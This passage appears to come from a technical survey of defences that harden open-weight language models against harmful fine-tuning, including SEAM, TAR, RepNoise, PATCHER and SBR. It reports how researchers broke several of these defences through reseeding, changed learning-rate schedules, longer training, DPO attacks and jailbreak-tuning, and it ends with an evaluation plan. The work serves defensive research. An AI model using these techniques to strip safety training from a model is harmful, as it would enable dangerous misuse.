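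$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\frac{g_b\big(\theta+\epsilon(\bar{g}_a - c\bar{g}_b)\big) - g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_b(\theta)\rVert} + \frac{g_a\big(\theta+\epsilon(\bar{g}_b - c\bar{g}_a)\big) - g_a(\theta)}{\lVert g_a(\theta)\rVert}\right].$$

Each training step computes both gradients, makes the two small moves on temporary copies, and combines the resulting estimate with the gradients of the unlearning and refusal terms. The estimate gets more accurate as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but when $\epsilon$ is too small, rounding errors make it less accurate. The coupling makes hardening take about three times as long.

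The two-parameter model shows why the cosine is not enough. With $v = 0.01$, the gradients at release still have a cosine of −1, yet the harmless loss at the end of the attack is only 0.52. The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, and in a well-trained model the harmless gradient is short. The unlearning term helps by forcing the attacker to take more steps, which lets the damage build up. Wang and colleagues found that attacks did less damage to the model's general ability without the unlearning term, and almost none without the coupling term.

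In their hardest test of generalisation, they hardened Llama-2-7B using seven categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven. The scores are percentages, and capability is the average accuracy on four standard tests:

| Attack strength | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
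| 1 (mildest) | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack left the hardened model performing close to chance. The mildest attack was more effective and narrowly met Wang and colleagues' criteria for a compromised model, which are a harmful score above 10% and capability above 30%. The trap depends on accumulated damage, so it is weakest against an attacker who stops early.

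After hardening with SEAM, the model wrongly refused 16% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 24%, and it could still learn to refuse fewer. It learned most harmless tasks as well as the original model did.

SDD gets a similar effect from data alone. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent, high-quality answers to something else. An attacker then has to undo this training by teaching the model to answer the question it was asked, which is intended to damage its general ability to follow instructions. The SDD loss does not measure the two gradients, so the link between harmful learning and lost ability depends on how the training generalises and is not guaranteed. SEAM enforces this link, but only at the weights it releases.

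Both methods assume that the attacker follows the harmful gradient and does not try to preserve the model's other abilities. In the two-parameter model, an attacker who trains on both the harmful and harmless losses can bring both to zero at $u = 2$ and $v = -0.5$, because lowering $v$ reduces the harmless loss once $u$ is above zero. Harmful and harmless abilities may be harder to separate in real models. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood an attack with an added term for harmless tasks, but they leave attacks designed to get around the trap to future research.

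### If the attacker uses a preference loss

In all the worked methods above, the harmful loss is an SFT loss. TokenBuncher and reward neutralisation, covered earlier, prepare a model to resist harmful reinforcement learning instead. Rosati and colleagues name reversed DPO as an attack that future work should test, and the gradients show why a defence built against SFT might not work against it.

Let $g_h$, $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the SFT losses on a harmful answer, a refusal and harmless data. A DPO pair that prefers the harmful answer has the gradient $\beta\sigma(-m)(g_h - g_r)$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the harmless loss by about

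$$-\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\langle g_h, g_c\rangle - \langle g_r, g_c\rangle\big].$$

SEAM makes the first inner product negative, which damages the model as intended, but it does not constrain the second. Training on refusals can make a model worse at harmless tasks by teaching it to refuse too much. The second product is then also negative and cancels part of the damage. This cancellation would be small at first, because a model that already refuses has a small $g_r$, and would grow as refusals became less likely.

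Booster has a similar gap, because it flattens the loss on harmful answers but does not stop an attacker from lowering the probability of refusals. Its simulated attack would not cover Yoon and colleagues' harmless preference pairs, which contain no harmful answers. The third template offers the most direct remedy. A developer could replace some of the simulated SFT steps with DPO steps, including steps on harmless pairs with refusals dispreferred, and penalise the model if it then refuses fewer harmful requests. The reference model would require extra computation, and the defence would still cover only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate.

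## Testing whether a hardened model stays safe

Papers that propose a hardening method usually test it against a few fixed attacks, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can repeat an attack, change its settings or train for longer, and needs to succeed only once. Other researchers have since tried these variations on most of the methods in the previous section, and little of the reported protection survived.

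### Repeating the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR on the hardened models that the developers had released. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had held fixed, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the hardened model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat after the same attack.

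TAR gave similar results. Before any attack, the hardened model correctly answered about 25% of WMDP's multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, the score expected from guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed to raise this score and a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

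Rosati and colleagues had already seen that RepNoise was sensitive to the random seed. The defence withstood three passes over the harmful data with one seed, but failed after one pass with another seed at the same learning rate. They used one standard seed for their main results and did not report averages.

Harmfulness scores for undefended models also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports scores from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs of the same ordinary fine-tuning job on a small Llama model. A gap of that size between two defences, each tested once, could be due to chance.

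Other small changes helped the attacker. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with Hugging Face's standard trainer, the attacks became more reliable, and a model defended with RepNoise was no safer than an undefended one. A different learning-rate schedule likewise removed TAR's protection. Under the original settings, the first few updates produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. The new schedule avoided this, and the attacker's loss fell smoothly. TAR's resistance may therefore have depended on a numerical instability that an attacker can correct.

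Qi and colleagues also tested whether the two methods had removed harmful information, as their developers intended. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on a small set of harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. When they fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that its developers wanted it to retain, it regained much of its accuracy on hazardous biology. Neither dataset contained the harmful information, so the models must have kept it.

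TAR's developers accepted some of these findings. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* now reports that the attacker's loss stays on a plateau for 500 steps regardless of the order of the data, and that results vary more after that. It originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. The developers also found that their training data had included material the model was meant to forget, and they released a corrected model. Qi and colleagues found the corrected model overly cautious about ordinary biology questions.

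### Training for longer

*A Few Steps Further* kept the attack fixed and varied only its length. It applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B). It then trained each hardened model on harmful answers for three passes over the same data, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The four undefended models went through the same attacks as controls.

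At 21 points in each run, the team collected responses to 1,000 new harmful requests. A judge model scored them from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to the person asking. The team also measured capability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

Every hardened model was more harmful at the end of its run than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six hardened models had harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

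The count of 72 out of 72 includes any increase in harmfulness, however small. The smallest was 0.022, which matters little if the model still refuses nearly everything. The comparison with the undefended models is better evidence. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not delay the attack by much.

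Some runs ended differently, as these results at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | not given | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | below 0.07 | below 0.07 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

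The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, since the model became harmful and scored better on the capability tests. With CTRAP, which aims to make the model collapse under harmful training, the attacked model lost only 7 points of capability. Qwen3 lost much more with VAA and ended with a score close to guessing.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general failure. The model's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. However, VAA had already made the model less useful to ordinary users. The hardened Zephyr scored 0.425 for capability at release, compared with 0.664 for the original.

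Each run used a single seed, so the exception could be partly luck, and so could some of the failures. The attack used one dataset and one objective, SFT on harmful answers. It ran for three passes, and VAA might have failed on Zephyr after more. The team did not test RepNoise or KT-IPA, the preference-based method from Cheng and colleagues, so the experiment does not directly test hardening with a preference-type loss.

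### Letting the attacker search for good settings

Real attackers can also try many settings and keep the best result. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a public test suite that does the same. For each pairing of a model and an attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and picks the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth.

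The limit on lost capability keeps the search realistic. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

The suite has nine attacks. Five train the model on harmful data: one uses full fine-tuning, one uses LoRA, one uses a multilingual dataset, one also plants a backdoor, and one also changes the style of the answers. A sixth, competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, trains the model on harmful requests framed so that following instructions conflicts with refusing. Two more train it on harmless data, and the last alters the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

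Hossain and colleagues ran these attacks on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters. In every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21. In smaller trials, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable.

Five of the 21 models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original model. CRL, which trains a model to keep harmful and harmless activity apart, gave no protection from malicious attacks. However, it reduced the average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it may help users who would otherwise weaken a model's safety by accident.

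The team also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. With Booster, SDD and two others, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

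These defences used default settings, which may not have suited the new models. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning cut Booster's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences, so a developer who had tested only the weak attack would have wrongly concluded that Booster nearly solved the problem.

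Taking the best of 40 trials inflates the scores a little, because some trials do well by chance. This also affects undefended models, so it cannot explain why the defences gave so little benefit. A more important limitation is that all the weight-changing attacks are supervised, so the results do not cover reinforcement learning, which defeated Booster in Feng and colleagues' tests.

### Why blocking some directions leaves others

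*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) explains these failures geometrically. A language model has billions of parameters, so many different changes to its weights can produce the same behaviour. A defence that blocks some of those changes leaves the rest available.

The gradient shows how this works. Suppose a defence blocks all movement along certain directions, and let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning them. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss, only the unblocked part can still change the weights:

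$$g_{\text{free}} = g - UU^\top g.$$

A small step of size $\eta$ then lowers the harmful loss by about $\eta\lVert g_{\text{free}}\rVert^2$. The decrease is zero only if the whole gradient lies in the blocked directions. If they contain 90% of its squared length, the attack runs at a tenth of its normal speed, and an attacker can compensate by training about ten times as long. The gradient also turns as the weights change, and may move into directions the defender never considered.

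Lu and colleagues tested the idea by training models on harmful data under three kinds of constraint:

- They kept the weights close to their original values. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance stayed at about 0.9, less than half of what ordinary task training produced, but the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%.
- They limited how far the model's internal activity could drift. The share of harmful responses rose from 12% to 59% while the drift hardly changed.
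- They confined the updates to a randomly chosen part of the weight space. Harmful behaviour returned in every trial.

The random trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lu and colleagues fixed only one side of each weight update at random. The other side was free, which left thousands of adjustable numbers in each large weight matrix. The trials therefore show that many large regions of the weight space contain a route to harmful behaviour, but not that almost any single direction leads to it. The argument also holds only if the unblocked directions always contain a usable route. That is plausible for an ordinary safety-trained model, but hardening might in principle close most of the routes.

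Their remedy constrains the point that all routes have to pass through. That point is the model's final internal state $h$, which determines the score of every possible next token. If $h$ stays the same at the end of a harmful prompt and the token vectors are frozen, the response has to begin in the same way. Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) therefore adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

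$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SBR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

$A$ is a small set of harmful prompts, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the safe model's final state. This resembles the earlier idea of adding harmful prompts to a customer's job, but it compares internal states instead of output probabilities.

After training on four ordinary tasks with 10% harmful data, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 5.7% of test requests with SBR, 62.3% with Booster and 70.7% with plain SFT. SBR matched plain SFT's accuracy on the tasks. On one task, a single prompt in $A$ was enough to bring the rate down to about 6%. Lu and colleagues explain this by showing that harmful prompts cluster in the final layer. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous may lie near the same cluster, so a provider should check SBR for over-refusal.

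Applying the penalty earlier, at layer 30 of 32, still left 55.9% of responses harmful because the last two layers could undo the constraint. SBR also works only while a provider controls the loss, so it does not protect released models.

### Simulating longer attacks

If hardening fails because the simulated attack is too short, the obvious response is to simulate a longer one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a method called PATCHER. TAR computes a new attack for every update to the defence, so the compute it needs grows quickly with the length of the attack. PATCHER instead reuses each attack many times.

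Training alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, $\delta$. In the defence stage, it trains the original model for up to 1,000 steps to refuse both with and without that change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PATCHER}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta).$$

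$\mathcal{L}_s$ is the safety loss from the previous section, and $\alpha$ is one half. After 15 rounds, adding a typical attack should no longer remove the model's refusals. Hardening took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The researchers then attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps, far longer than the simulated attacks. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three benchmarks. The first three rows are also averages over five seeds:

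| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, same source of harmful data as in hardening | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| SFT, second source | 55.6 | 34.6 |
| SFT, third source | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| SFT, higher learning rate | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| DPO followed by SFT, first setting | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| DPO followed by SFT, second setting | 40.7 | 42.1 |

PATCHER cut the success rate by more than half against the kind of attack used in its training. Its lead over ordinary safety training did not shrink as the attack ran for more steps on the same data, which counts against the idea that an attacker can always defeat the defence by training longer. The lead was smaller when the attacker used unfamiliar harmful data or had more examples. On Llama 3 8B, PATCHER lowered attack success from 76.8% to 46.0%, which is a large improvement but still leaves the model unsafe.

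PATCHER's advantage almost vanished when the attacker used DPO. During those attacks, the probability of safe responses fell sharply after about 500 steps, although the probability of the harmful answers in the data did not rise steadily. One would expect this weakness from the DPO gradient, since PATCHER's simulated attacks had used only SFT. The researchers suggest mixing several losses into the simulated attacks, but they have not tested this.

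### Can the defender keep ahead?

The theory behind PATCHER helps to show how far longer simulations can go. It compares each hardening update with an ideal one that accounts exactly for a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. If the simulated attack has $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the relative error is at most about

$$\eta\big[M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big].$$

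$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The proof assumes that the real attack uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one.

A longer simulation shrinks only the second term, while the first keeps growing with the length of the real attack. If $M_-$ equals $M_+G$ and the real attack takes 2,000 steps, simulating 300 steps instead of 50 lowers the bound by 6%, and simulating all 2,000 lowers it by about half. In the experiments, going from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot and further increases helped less, so the bound explains little of PATCHER's success. It also gives no reason to expect protection against arbitrarily long attacks.

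Some hardening methods try to slow an attack by giving the harmful loss a high condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. Gradient descent is slow on such a surface because a step small enough for the high-curvature directions makes little progress along the low-curvature ones. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high $\kappa$ is not enough, and that the gradients of the harmful loss must also be small. The paper's method, BECON, trains for both properties.

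Their theorem covers a simplified loss with a single minimum and positive curvature everywhere. With a well-chosen step size, the gap between the harmful loss and its minimum shrinks to at most $(1-1/\kappa)^t$ of its starting value after $t$ steps. If $\kappa$ is 1,000, at most 37% of the gap remains after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. Doubling $\kappa$ roughly doubles the number of steps in this guarantee, but an attacker who takes enough steps can still bring the loss close to its minimum. Real models have more complicated losses, so a plateau could last longer or end sooner than this suggests.

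Hardening may still be useful, because most attackers have less computing power than a large developer. It only has to make an attack require more resources than the alternatives, such as fine-tuning a different open model that nobody has hardened. Hardening can therefore achieve most when the released model has dangerous abilities that other open models lack. None of these studies compared the resources needed to attack a hardened model with those needed for the alternatives.

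### An evaluation plan

A developer should first decide exactly what the test should establish. Qi and colleagues point to household safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would specify which training objectives it can withstand, for how much training, and how much capability it must lose for the attack to count as stopped.

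The tests should include several objectives, since each can expose a different weakness:

| Training objective | What it tests |
|---|---|
| SFT on harmful answers | The attack that most hardening methods were designed for |
| SFT on harmless data | Whether ordinary users would undo the hardening by accident |
| DPO and ORPO with harmful answers preferred | Whether the defence holds when training also pushes refusals down |
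| DPO on harmless pairs with refusals dispreferred | Whether refusals survive an attack with no harmful text |
| GRPO with a harmful reward | Whether the model's own rare compliant answers are enough to restore compliance |

Kuo and colleagues showed that a developer also needs to test tampering that involves no training.

**Increasing budgets.** The shortest attack should be at least as long as the one simulated during hardening. The developer can then keep doubling the length until harmfulness levels off or the model loses its capability. Each length needs its own run, because a learning-rate schedule for a long attack makes slow progress at the start, and an early checkpoint from that run can make a short attack look weaker than it is. The developer should also vary the number of different harmful examples, since more examples weakened PATCHER even when more steps did not.

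**An undefended control.** Running the same attack on the unhardened model shows how much of the result is due to the defence. Under the same DPO attack, PATCHER allowed 42.1% and ordinary safety training allowed 40.7%, so hardening had not helped. Comparing PATCHER's figure with the 51.1% that ordinary safety training allowed under SFT would wrongly suggest that it had. If the control stays safe, the attack was too weak to test the defence.

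An attacker can stop at whichever checkpoint is most useful, so testing only the final one may underestimate the danger. Qwen3 hardened with VAA ended at a harmfulness of 0.241 but had reached 0.363 earlier. The developer should look for the most harmful checkpoint that keeps, say, 90% of the unhardened model's capability. Using the hardened model as the baseline would hide any capability lost during hardening. For example, Zephyr hardened with CTRAP ended 13% below its own starting capability but 25% below that of the original model. The developer should also test separately for over-refusal before release.

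**Repeated seeds.** Suppose an attack breaks a defence in one run out of five. A developer who tests the defence once has an 80% chance of seeing the attack fail, while an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. After five failed attacks in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is still 45%, and after twenty it is 14%. The developer should report the worst run as well as the average, and should also repeat the hardening with different seeds.

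Running every combination would take a lot of compute, but one successful attack is enough to disprove a claim of durability. The developer can therefore start with a long SFT attack at several learning rates, which would have broken most of the defences in this section. If the model stays safe, the developer can try DPO and reinforcement learning next, and do the many repeated runs only if no single run has succeeded.
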